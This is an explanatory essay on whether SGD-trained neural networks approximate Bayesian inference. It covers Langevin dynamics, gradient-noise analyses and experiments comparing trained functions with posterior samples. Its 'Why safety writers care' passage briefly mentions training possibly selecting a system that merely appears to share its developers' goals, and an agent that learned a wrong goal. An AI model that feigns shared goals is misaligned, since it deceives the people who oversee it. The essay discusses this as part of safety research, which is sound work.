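# Whether SGD-trained networks approximate Bayesian inference, and what depends on the answer

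## What it means to call a trained network Bayesian

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and a weight for each one. It multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for training neural networks, instead keeps a single candidate solution and adjusts it in small steps. Many researchers have nevertheless argued that the outcome is approximately Bayesian, and several arguments in AI safety rest on that assumption. But "approximately Bayesian" has at least four meanings, and a network can fit one of them without fitting the others.

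### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Once the weights are fixed, the network turns any input into an output. A predictor outputs a list of probabilities, for instance one for each possible next word of a text or each possible label of an image.

Log loss scores such a prediction as minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. If the network gave the event a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.15 bits. At 0.5 the loss is 1 bit and at 0.1 it is 3.3 bits, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

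Gradient descent repeatedly computes which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest and makes that change. SGD estimates the change from a small random batch of the training data at each step, which saves computation but makes the steps noisy. Training also starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data usually end at different weights.

Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that a large network has a vast number of weight settings that fit its training examples perfectly but disagree widely on other inputs, so training may end at different functions. Even a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. If a Bayesian description of training is right, that preference comes from the prior probabilities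 of the hypotheses.

### A coin with two possible biases

A coin lands heads with probability either 0.5 or 0.9, and the two are equally likely at the outset. These starting probabilities, one half each, are the prior. The coin then lands heads three times. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of that result if the hypothesis is true, which is 0.5³ = 0.125 for the fair coin and 0.9³ = 0.729 for the biased one. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior and rescaling so that the two sum to 1 gives the posterior, which is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) = 0.85 for the biased coin and 0.15 for the fair one.

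A learner can turn this posterior into a forecast for the fourth flip in several ways. The posterior predictive averages the forecasts of all hypotheses by posterior weight, which gives 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.84. A posterior sample is one hypothesis drawn at random according to its posterior probability, so its forecast is 0.9 in 85% of draws and 0.5 in the rest. A learner that keeps only the best hypothesis always forecasts 0.9. The last column below gives each method's log loss on the fourth flip, averaged over the posterior.

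| Method | Probability of heads | Expected log loss (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior predictive | 0.84 | 0.631 |
| Single best hypothesis | 0.9 | 0.655 |
| One posterior sample | 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.705 |

No coin on the list has a bias of 0.84, so neither sampling one coin nor picking the best-fitting one can produce the averaged forecast. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) says that the best-fit method, when applied to networks, "is not Bayesian inference" because it uses only one setting of the weights.

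More data can make the difference disappear. After ten heads in a row, the posterior on the biased coin is 0.997 and the posterior predictive is 0.899, so all three methods nearly always agree. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) makes the same point about networks. Ordinary training in effect replaces the posterior with a spike at one weight setting, which does little harm if the posterior is sharply peaked and predictions hardly vary across the peak. Networks often don't meet these conditions, because different regions of the posterior can hold solutions that behave differently. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) observes that the gap between the average performance of individual samples and the performance of the averaged prediction is especially wide in deep learning.

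The temperature T controls how much weight the learner gives the data relative to the prior. To compute a tempered posterior, the learner raises the likelihood to the power 1/T before multiplying it by the prior. At T = 0.5, the coin's likelihoods become 0.016 and 0.531, and the posterior on the biased coin rises to 0.97, as if the learner had seen six heads instead of three. At T = 2, it falls to 0.71. As T approaches zero, all the posterior weight moves to the hypothesis that fits the data best.

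### From coins to weights and functions

For a network, each setting of the weights is a hypothesis. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write out the correspondence. The likelihood of the training labels under weights w is e^(−H(w)), where H(w) is the total log loss in natural-logarithm units, so a low loss and a high likelihood are the same thing. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero adds a penalty for large weights, which many engineers use anyway. The weight posterior is then

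p(w | data) ∝ p(w) · e^(−H(w)),

and the weights that minimize the penalized loss sit at its peak. If training simply finds the minimum, it delivers the counterpart of "0.9": a best fit, neither a sample nor an average.

Many weight settings compute the same function. In the simplest case, which Smith and Le mention, swapping two hidden units (the internal nodes between input and output) along with their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, therefore work with the parameter-function map, which sends each weight setting to the function it computes. The prior probability of a function f is the chance that randomly drawn weights compute f. Its posterior probability is the fraction of networks that compute f among randomly drawn networks that make no errors on the training set. They define a matching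 quantity for the optimizer, the probability that a training run from random starting weights ends at f.

### Four claims

Writers use nearly the same words for different ideas. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) describes SGD as "a form of approximate Bayesian inference", meaning that the path of the weights during training can act as a sampler. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* also views ordinary training as approximate Bayesian inference, but because a single setting of the weights stands in for the whole posterior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses "amortized Bayesian inference" for what happens after training, when a network with fixed weights reads examples in its input. "Amortized" means that the network learned the computationally demanding inference rule once, during training, and reuses it without explicitly running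 Bayes' rule.

It helps to give the claims names.

1. The weight-posterior claim: over many training runs, the final weights that SGD reaches follow the weight posterior.
2. The function-posterior claim: over many training runs, the functions that SGD finds follow the function posterior.
3. The in-context claim: with its weights fixed, the trained network reads a sequence and predicts what comes next as the posterior predictive would.
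4. The Solomonoff claim: the predictor as a whole behaves like Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian prediction over all computable hypotheses with more weight on shorter programs.

The claims differ in what counts as data and as prior. In the weight-posterior and function-posterior claims, the data are the training set, and the prior is usually the distribution the starting weights are drawn from. In the in-context claim, the data are the symbols in the network's input so far, and the prior is the mix of tasks it was trained on. That prior may be unrelated to the starting weights.

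The weight-posterior claim is the most demanding claim about training runs. *MCMC* (2025) gives the default view that SGD looks for a point that minimizes the loss, while sampling the posterior requires a modified algorithm, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to each step. SGD already has noise from the random batches, but *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) notes that this noise is more structured than the Gaussian noise in the Langevin theory. Any procedure that satisfied the weight-posterior claim would also satisfy the function-posterior claim, since correct frequencies for weights add up to correct frequencies for functions.

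The converse is false, because a training procedure can match the posterior over functions without matching the posterior over weights. Suppose a tiny network has four weight settings, all equally likely beforehand. A and A′ give heads a probability of 0.9, while B and B′ give it 0.5. After three heads, the weight posterior is 0.43 on each of A and A′ and 0.07 on each of B and B′. A training procedure that ends at A in 85% of runs and at B in the other 15% finds the two functions in their posterior proportions, but it never reaches A′ or B′, which together hold half of the weight posterior.

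The in-context claim can hold even when both claims about training fail. Suppose a network is trained on a finite set of flip sequences, each from a newly chosen coin with bias 0.5 or 0.9. Suppose also that every training run ends at the same weights, and that these weights give the correct posterior predictive after every sequence, such as 0.84 for heads after three heads. The network then makes perfect Bayesian forecasts of the coins. But the training procedure isn't a posterior sampler in any sense, because a finite training set leaves some posterior weight on functions with slightly different forecasts, and the procedure never produces them.

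A training procedure can also sample from the Bayesian posterior without producing networks that update on their inputs. For example, a network might have a single adjustable bias that sets its forecast probability of heads to 0.5 or 0.9, with equal prior probability on each. A procedure that fits this network to three heads, and returns 0.9 in 85% of runs and 0.5 in 15%, samples the posterior exactly. But each trained network forecasts the same probability however many flips it is then given.

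Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, ran an experiment close to the coin example. They trained one transformer on sequences from coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. The posterior predictive for the training coins has the lowest expected log loss, so the first network should predict better if it uses the fact that only two biases occur. On test sequences from 0.2 and 0.8 coins, its total log loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second network's. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, which matches to well within the statistical error of 0.015. This is good evidence for the in-context claim on coins, but it doesn't show how the final weights would vary over many runs.

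It also leaves open what the network computes internally, as Feder and Urbanke caution. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, point out that different posteriors can yield identical predictions. A learner certain that the coin's bias is 0.84 makes the same forecast for the fourth flip as the learner with weights 0.85 and 0.15. Their forecasts differ only further ahead. The first learner gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.71, and the second gives 0.73. Aswadi and colleagues therefore let a trained network generate long continuations and treat the share of ones in each completed sequence as a draw from the network's implied posterior. After a prompt with 5 ones in 32 flips, the draws tracked the exact posterior closely. This check isn't available for ordinary text because, as *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) notes, nobody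 knows the true posterior for natural language.

The Solomonoff claim is stronger than the in-context claim. After a hundred heads, a network that had learned the two-coin prior exactly would still give heads a probability of 0.9, since its training never included a coin that always lands heads. Solomonoff induction also gives weight to the very short program "print heads forever", so its probability for heads approaches 1. A network can therefore match the posterior predictive for its own training tasks without resembling a universal predictor.

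### What "approximately" can mean

No trained network satisfies any of these claims exactly, and researchers who report approximate agreement measure different things.

Average error is the usual measure for the in-context claim. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses the squared difference between the network's prediction and the exact Bayesian one, averaged over 1,000 trials. Feder and Urbanke use extra log loss, and on their harder sources report gaps below 0.01 bits per symbol for the largest models. The average can be small even if the network makes a large error on rare sequences. Suppose a network trained on the two coins is perfect except after ten straight tails, where it gives heads a probability of 0.99 when the correct probability is almost exactly 0.5. About one sequence in 2,000 starts that way, so the mistake adds roughly 0.001 bits to the average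 loss on the eleventh flip.

For the function-posterior claim, agreement often means that SGD finds the probable functions most often and in about the right order. Mingard and colleagues train between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks per experiment, count how often each function appears, and compare the counts with estimates of the posterior. They call the posterior the "first order determinant" of what SGD finds and allow for second-order differences that depend on training settings. A correct ranking can still hide large errors in the odds. If training ended at "0.9" in 97% of runs and its posterior probability were 85%, the order would be correct but the odds would be off by a factor of nearly six. An error of that size barely changes the ordering of functions whose probabilities differ by many powers of ten.

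The approximation's accuracy on rare solutions is much harder to establish. If a function has a posterior probability of one in a hundred million, a million training runs will very probably never produce it, whether SGD reaches it at the posterior rate, at ten times that rate, or not at all. Claims about such functions have to come from theory or from some method other than counting training runs.

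### Why safety writers care

Two networks can behave identically on familiar inputs and differently elsewhere, so tests on familiar inputs cannot distinguish them. Levine describes an agent trained in a video game to collect an object that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to move right instead, which only became apparent when the object was placed somewhere else. If training amounts to sampling from a posterior, a theorist might estimate the probability of unwanted solutions like this one from their prior weight. Some writers have used arguments of this form to discuss whether training would select a system that merely appears to share its developers' goals. Others propose safety guarantees for a predictor that averages over many hypotheses, which requires a posterior predictive rather than a sample, and still others reason about powerful predictors as bounded versions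 of Solomonoff induction. The required accuracy also varies, since even one bad network or response in a million may matter when the possible harm is large.

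## When gradient noise samples a posterior over weights

The noise from SGD's random batches keeps the weights jittering around a minimum of the loss. If the jitter spread them out in proportion to posterior probability, the weight-posterior claim would hold. For simple loss surfaces, a short calculation shows that the spread matches the posterior only if the noise has a particular shape and the learning rate (the number that multiplies the gradient in each step) has one particular value.

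### Langevin dynamics and SGLD

Langevin dynamics is a sampling method that combines downhill steps with added noise. Let C(w) be the total penalized training loss, so that the posterior is proportional to e^(−C(w)). Each step is

w ← w − (ε/2)·∇C(w) + √ε·z,

where ε is the step size, ∇C(w) is the gradient, and z is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction.

A single weight shows why this works. Suppose the average loss per example is a parabola with second derivative h, and the prior is flat enough to ignore. With n examples, C has second derivative nh, and the posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/(nh). If the weight has variance v across many runs, the downhill part of a step lowers that variance by about εnhv, and the noise raises it by ε. The two changes cancel when v equals the posterior variance, 1/(nh), regardless of ε as long as the steps are small.

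Computing ∇C takes a pass through the whole training set, so Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (SGLD), estimated it from a batch, as SGD does, and kept the added noise. The batch also contributes noise, but halving the step size ε halves the variance of the added noise and quarters the variance of the batch noise. As ε shrinks, the added noise dominates and SGLD approaches true Langevin dynamics. Welling and Teh require the step sizes to have an infinite sum, so that the weights can reach the high-probability region from any starting point, and their squares to have a finite sum. However, smaller steps explore the posterior more slowly.

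They demonstrated the method on a model with two parameters and 100 data points, whose posterior has two peaks. After 10,000 passes through the data, the samples reproduced the true posterior very accurately. Their other tests used logistic regression and independent component analysis, so none involved a neural network.

Theorists now often study SGLD instead of ordinary training because they know which distribution it samples. For example, *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) derives from the posterior how the test error of a two-layer network should fall as the training set grows. Its refined theory agrees well with the errors measured in networks trained with SGLD. This supports the paper's approximation of the posterior but doesn't show whether ordinary SGD would give the same curve.

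### Batch noise around a single minimum

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, asked whether batch noise could do the sampling without any added noise. They considered SGD with a constant learning rate η near a minimum and made four assumptions:

- The batch noise is Gaussian.
- Its covariance is the same everywhere near the minimum.
- The steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion.
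- The loss is a parabola that curves upwards in every direction.

Under these assumptions the weights follow an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is a random walk with a pull back towards the centre. Their long-run distribution is a bell curve.

For one weight, let s² be the variance of the gradient from a single example. A batch of B examples then gives a gradient with variance s²/B. Each SGD step lowers the variance of the weight by about 2ηhv and raises it by η²s²/B, so the two balance at

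v = ηs²/(2Bh).

This result depends on the learning rate η, unlike the Langevin one, because SGD multiplies the batch noise by η. The noise it adds to each step therefore has variance proportional to η², whereas Langevin dynamics adds noise with variance proportional to the step size. Setting v equal to the posterior variance 1/(nh) gives η = 2B/(ns²).

With n = 50,000, B = 100 and h = s² = 1, batch noise has exactly the variance that Langevin dynamics would add when the learning rate η is 0.004. At η = 0.1, the variance of the weight is 0.0005 instead of 0.00002, so the variance is 25 times too large and the standard deviation is 5 times too large.

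Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) run at the matching learning rate would have both batch noise and added noise, so its variance would be twice the posterior's. The equivalent learning rate would have to fall to 0.00004 for the added noise to have 100 times the variance of the batch noise. Mandt and colleagues show more generally that SGLD with a constant step size overestimates the posterior's spread.

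Momentum moves the weights along a running average of past gradients. In the same analysis, it widens the bell curve by a constant factor without changing its shape. At the common momentum setting of 0.9, the factor is 10, so the matching learning rate in the example drops to 0.0004.

Mandt and colleagues found that the spread of the weights in a linear regression for wine quality was close to what their formula predicted. They also showed that well-tuned SGD can come close to the exact posterior in linear and logistic regression. Those models have a single bowl-shaped minimum, so the experiments don't test the assumption that is hardest to defend for neural networks.

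### More than one direction

With several weights, SGD's variance has to match the posterior's in every direction. If the noise and the curvature share the same axes, SGD's variance in direction i is ηs_i²/(2Bh_i), and the posterior's is 1/(nh_i). Setting these equal cancels the curvature, as before, and gives η = 2B/(ns_i²). One learning rate can satisfy this for every i only if the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions.

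In practice, gradient noise tends to be larger in steeper directions. Welling and Teh use a standard approximation in which the variance of the per-example gradients equals the curvature of the average loss. If that holds exactly, so that s_i² = h_i, then SGD's variance is η/(2B) in every direction, whereas the posterior's variance is larger in flat directions than in steep ones. The table gives the variances for one steep and one flat direction, with n and B as before.

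| | Steep direction (h = 1) | Flat direction (h = 0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior | 0.00002 | 0.002 |
| SGD at η = 0.004 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| SGD at η = 0.0079 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |

Mandt and colleagues prove that the learning rate in the last row is the best single choice for minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Even at that rate, the spread is twice as wide as it should be in the steep direction and 50 times too narrow in the flat one.

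Under their assumptions, multiplying each gradient by a suitably scaled inverse of the noise covariance restores the exact posterior. The full matrix is impractical for large models because it has a trillion entries for a million weights. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam use a correction that needs less computation, dividing each weight's gradient by roughly the square root of its recent average squared value. If s_i² = h_i, this gives the flat direction in the table 10 times the variance of the steep one. In the posterior, that ratio is 100, so the adaptive step corrects the shape only partly, even ignoring Adam's other features.

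### How noise selects among minima

A network's loss surface has many minima, and a posterior sampler must also visit each of them with the right frequency. Smith and Le write the posterior weight of a minimum, which they call its evidence, as

evidence ≈ exp(−C₀ − ½ Σ ln(k_i/k₀)),

where C₀ is the value of C at the minimum, the k_i are the curvatures of C there, and k₀ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The first term rewards depth. The sum rewards breadth, because a broad minimum occupies more of the space of weights. If two minima are equally deep and one has a quarter of the other's curvature in ten directions, the broader one has 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the evidence.

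Langevin dynamics eventually visits minima in proportion to their evidence. Smith and Le say SGD would do something similar at a different temperature if its noise were equal in all directions and constant across the surface, but that batch noise meets neither condition. They define a noise scale g ≈ ηn/B, which corresponds to a temperature of T = gs²/2 in the one-weight example. The learning rate of 0.1 gives g = 50 and T = 25, the same factor of 25 as before.

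The temperature can change which minimum a sampler visits more often. Suppose the sharper of the two minima is also deeper by 10 units of total loss, which is only 0.0002 per example over 50,000 training examples. At T = 1, the extra depth multiplies the odds of visiting the sharp minimum by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This outweighs the factor of 1,000 for breadth, so the sampler visits the sharp minimum about 20 times as often as the broad one. At T = 25, the depth factor falls to e^0.4, or about 1.5, while the breadth factor stays the same as long as the bowls remain roughly parabolic. The sampler then visits the broad minimum about 700 times as often as the sharp one.

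Smith and Le tested how the noise scale g affects training, using a network with 800 hidden units and 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Test accuracy was highest at an intermediate batch size, as expected if training must trade the depth of a minimum against its breadth. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. It also grew with training set size and momentum as the formula for g predicts. This is good evidence that g controls how much the noise affects the result. But they measured accuracy and did not count how often training ended in each minimum, so the experiment can't distinguish a posterior sampler from any other process that drifts towards broad minima. The advantage of small batches shrank considerably when they added a penalty on large weights.

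### Flat valleys and unfinished runs

The weakest of these premises is that the minimum is bowl-shaped. In trained networks, nearly all the curvatures are close to zero, so a minimum is usually part of a valley along which the loss barely changes. In directions where h = 0, nothing pulls the weights back, and the formula ηs²/(2Bh) has no finite value. The posterior is still well defined there, because the prior limits how far it extends.

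SGD also takes a long time to equilibrate along nearly flat directions. The influence of the starting point along a direction fades after roughly 1/(ηh) steps. At η = 0.004 and h = 1, that is 250 steps, or half a pass through the 50,000 examples. At h = 0.0001, it is 2.5 million steps, or 5,000 passes. Moving from one minimum to another can take even longer, since the waiting time typically grows exponentially with the barrier's height. Engineers also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which shrinks the jitter and leaves the network close to whichever minimum it has reached.

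Starting many runs from different random weights isn't enough by itself to sample the posterior. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, treat gradient descent as Langevin dynamics at temperature zero, which removes the noise. In their toy example, the runs gather at the peaks of the posterior. Adding Langevin noise back to each run makes the collection sample the posterior correctly in the long run, provided the step sizes meet the usual conditions.

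These details matter even when training is long and the noise is small, because the result depends on which limit is taken first. If Langevin dynamics runs forever at a fixed temperature and the temperature then goes to zero, the distribution concentrates on the best minima anywhere on the loss surface. If the temperature goes to zero first, the dynamics become gradient descent, which reaches a minimum downhill from its start and stays there however long training continues.

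The order also matters when every point in a valley fits the training data equally well. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies noisy motion that starts in the zero-loss set as the pull towards that set becomes very strong. One of his examples, with particular exponents filled in, is the loss x⁴y², which is zero on both axes. The low-loss valley around the x-axis has width proportional to 1/x², so it widens towards the origin. Random motion has more room on the wider side, which produces an average drift of −2/x towards the origin. The process reaches the origin, crosses to the y-axis and stays on it.

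The y-axis is more degenerate than the x-axis. Its local learning coefficient is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for the x-axis. This coefficient is the exponent that describes how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted loss goes to zero. In general, Larsson's analysis suggests that the process moves into ever more degenerate parts of the zero-loss set and ends in the most degenerate part it can reach without leaving the set. A posterior concentrates on the most degenerate part of the whole set, so the two can disagree if the set is disconnected. This comparison is an inference from his results, not one of his theorems.

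Larsson derives the candidate motion on each part of the set but doesn't prove that the full process converges to it. He also assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and that the loss is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), which excludes networks with many common activation functions. The noise assumption matters because batch noise vanishes when a network fits every example exactly under squared loss. Each example's gradient is then zero, so nothing moves SGD along the valley. Larsson's mechanism applies more directly to SGLD, which keeps adding noise.

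### Diffusion through a porous loss surface

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to describe ordinary SGD without assuming isolated minima. They start with how far the weights move from their starting point. In ordinary diffusion, this distance typically grows with the square root of time. Late in training, it usually grows more slowly, which is called subdiffusion. They compare this to water seeping through soil, slowed by dead ends and narrow channels, with low-loss regions corresponding to the pores.

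Their model uses the local learning coefficient λ for the amount of low-loss volume around a point. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how much of that volume SGD reaches, since the volume visited by time t grows as t^(d_s/2). A relation from the physics of porous materials then gives the distance travelled:

distance ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ)).

An exponent of 1/2 means ordinary diffusion, and a lower exponent means subdiffusion. The use of λ here rests partly on analogy, because the physical relation describes how volume scales with length, while λ describes how volume scales with loss. For an ordinary parabola in d dimensions, these exponents are d and d/2 respectively.

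They then look for a steady state, a distribution over weights that further training leaves unchanged. Within a region where λ is roughly constant, they derive

p(w) ∝ e^(−γL(w)/D),

where L is the average loss, γ sets the strength of the gradient's pull and D is a diffusion coefficient. The likelihood of m training examples is e^(−mL(w)). With γ = 1, the steady state is therefore the likelihood tempered at T = mD. The formula contains no prior, and the authors multiply one in afterwards to obtain a posterior.

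The coefficient D represents accessibility and is set to ξ^(2−2λ/d_s), where ξ is the length scale over which the motion is averaged. The degree of tempering therefore depends on how degenerate a region is and how easily SGD spreads through it. SGD's solutions can then be more concentrated than the posterior in some regions because SGD has little chance of reaching others. At a fixed d_s, lowering λ speeds up diffusion if ξ is above 1 and slows it if ξ is below 1.

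The experiments on movement used three small language models, trained further on the simple stories they had originally learned from. The distance the weights moved followed a power law in the amount of training, with exponents between 0.32 and 0.49 and an r² of 0.98. For the smallest model, λ was 32 and d_s was 21.4, which gives an exponent of 0.33. Ten times as much training would then multiply the distance by 2.1, compared with 3.2 for ordinary diffusion. Three image classifiers, fine-tuned first with an adaptive optimizer and then with SGD at a low learning rate, had exponents of 0.004 or less, so ten times as much training would add less than 1% to the distance.

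These fits support the power law but don't test the relation behind it. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate d_s by multiplying the fitted slope of log distance against log time by 2λ, so the formula for distance fits by construction whenever the power law does. They also report that d_s stays at or below λ, as their theory predicts, but with d_s calculated this way, that is equivalent to the exponent being at most 1/2.

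The moons experiment tests the steady state more directly. Many identical networks were trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, and SGLD was used to approximate the posterior. The solutions were then sorted into clusters to compare the share that fell into each. SGD ended in one cluster noticeably more often than SGLD did. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the KL divergence between the SGD and SGLD shares was 0.009, about the same as between a 50–50 split and a 57–43 split.

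The agreement is close, but the test is easy. The authors chose ξ by comparing how well the theory matched the observed SGD distribution at different values, so the 0.009 partly reflects that fit. The shares per cluster also don't show whether the weights have the right spread within a cluster. SGLD only approximates the posterior. A constant step size widens the distribution of its samples, and a single chain can move too rarely between separate peaks, so an error in the reference could hide an error in the theory or be mistaken for one.

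The derivation also has a gap, at the point where Mandt and colleagues' match fails. Hennick and De Baerdemacker replace the direction-dependent noise of SGD with a single number, D, and justify this by showing that the difference becomes arbitrarily small for a low learning rate or a large batch. But all of the batch noise becomes small in that limit. Noise that is 100 times stronger in one direction than in another stays 100 times stronger however low the learning rate gets, and the shape of the steady state depends on that ratio.

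They also assume that a steady state exists, and acknowledge that label noise could keep the weights circulating indefinitely. In the conference version of *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) state the result more cautiously, applying it to "vanilla SGD" and its local steady state "(if it exists)". The theory doesn't cover Adam, under which the spectral dimension can change during training.

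Some predictions from a posterior also hold for networks trained with Adam, without a theorem that explains why. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) calculated the posterior for a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, on the task of copying the previous symbol. They predicted that the most probable attention pattern would jump from averaging over all positions to copying once the training set reached about 300 sequences. They found this transition with both Bayesian sampling and standard Adam training. However, Adam could produce the predicted attention pattern without sampling weights from the posterior.

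## Whether training finds functions in proportion to their posterior probability

Even if SGD does not sample weights from their posterior, the probability that it finds a given function may still match that function's posterior probability. Researchers test this by comparing the fraction of training runs that end at each function with the function's posterior probability.

### The prior over functions

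Write M for the parameter-function map, which takes weights to functions, and p(w) for the distribution of the starting weights. The prior probability of a function f is then

P(f) = Pr[M(w) = f], with w drawn from p(w).

A function is compatible with a training set S if it gets every training label right. With a likelihood of 1 for compatible functions and 0 for the others, the posterior of a compatible function is

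P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all compatible functions. The data rule functions out but don't rank the ones that remain, so any preference among those comes from the prior.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, measured this prior for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions of seven binary inputs. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of possible functions. By that formula, about 1.1% of random networks compute the most common function. They estimate that the prior spans 39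 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated from the fitted curve, since ten billion draws cover only about ten orders of magnitude.

The common functions were simple, in the sense that their lists of outputs compress well. Valle Pérez and colleagues connect this to a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest program that produces f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound limits how common a complex function can be. It doesn't prove that simple functions are common, because a uniform prior satisfies it too, so the evidence for a simplicity bias comes from the sampling. The bias isn't universal either. Mingard and colleagues note that it starts to disappear in deep networks with certain activation functions, such as tanh, when the random weights are large enough.

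Valle Pérez and colleagues used the prior to explain why networks predict well on new data. For a learner that samples from the posterior, a PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the expected error ε on new examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets of m examples,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

With m = 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 2.4% if random weights fit the whole training set with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Under a uniform prior over functions, that probability would be 2^(−10,000) and the bound would rise to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The guarantee therefore depends on a strongly biased prior. It also depends on an assumption that the paper states only informally, that SGD samples the zero-error region "close to uniformly".

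### A million training runs

Mingard and colleagues tested that assumption. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, using 10,000 MNIST images. Each run started from new random weights and stopped after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. After each run, they recorded the network's labels on 100 test images and treated this string of labels as the function. About 10³⁰ such functions fit the training set.

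Random weights would practically never fit 10,000 labels, so the team needed another way to sample the posterior. They used a Gaussian process, which is the distribution over functions that a network with random weights approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. Under this distribution, the outputs on any set of images are jointly Gaussian, so with squared-error loss the posterior has an exact formula and is easy to sample.

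A million SGD runs and a million posterior samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A function's probability under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its posterior probability, and a few tens of functions made up 90% of the total for each method. Mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. A learner that chose evenly among the functions that fit the training data would get about half of the test images wrong and almost never find the same function twice. The prior therefore explains most of SGD's preference for accurate functions on this task.

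Mingard and colleagues give a heuristic reason for the match. A function's volume is the probability of the weights that compute it, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which SGD reaches it. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, a function with a much larger volume will usually have a larger basin too, even though the two need not be proportional. If this explanation is right, the match should get worse when the posterior is spread more evenly across functions.

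### Other data, architectures and optimizers

Randomizing 20% of the training labels, which flattens the posterior, made the match worse. Classifying film reviews with an LSTM (a network that reads text one word at a time) and classifying radar signals from the ionosphere also gave less overlap than classifying the digits. The table shows how much of each method's probability lies on functions that both methods found.

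| Task and optimizer | Share of posterior samples | Share of training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, SGD | 99.96% | 97.70% |
| Digits with 20% random labels, SGD | 99.3% | 24.3% |
| Film reviews, LSTM with Adadelta | 54.1% | 77.0% |
| Radar signals, Adam | 43.1% | 99.8% |

With noisy labels, SGD found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but three quarters of its runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample. Its mean error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the posterior. The LSTM figures are harder to interpret because they come from only 2,200 training runs and 26,000 posterior samples. Samples that small can have many functions not in common even when they come from identical distributions.

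Training set size had a similar effect. With 1,000 digit images instead of 10,000, functions in the posterior sample made up only about 40% of what the Adagrad optimizer found. The match was very close for a convolutional network, an architecture designed for images. On pictures of clothing, one function made up more than 99% of the samples from both SGD and the posterior. Adding max-pooling, a standard way of summarizing neighbouring parts of an image, raised the probability of the best common function under both the posterior and Adam.

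The choice of optimizer and its settings also changed which functions training tended to find. With the same digits, network and batch size, mean error ranged from 1.02% with RMSprop to 2.63% with Adagrad. Adam's error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size went from 32 to 512, and quadrupling the learning rate brought it down to 2.14%. The posterior is the same in all these cases, so it can't explain the differences. These differences are small compared with the gap between 2% and 50%, but an error that more than doubles would matter in many applications.

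Even an idealized form of gradient descent departs from the posterior. The neural tangent kernel describes gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with an infinitesimal learning rate. In ten million samples, it never produced some fairly common functions, which together made up 22.5% of the posterior's probability and 34.2% of SGD's. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the infinitesimal learning rate was the cause but had not established this.

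### What 100 test images can distinguish

This study treats two networks as the same function if they agree on the 100 test images, however much they disagree elsewhere. A larger test set would separate them, but this quickly becomes impractical because doubling the set's size roughly squares the number of runs needed.

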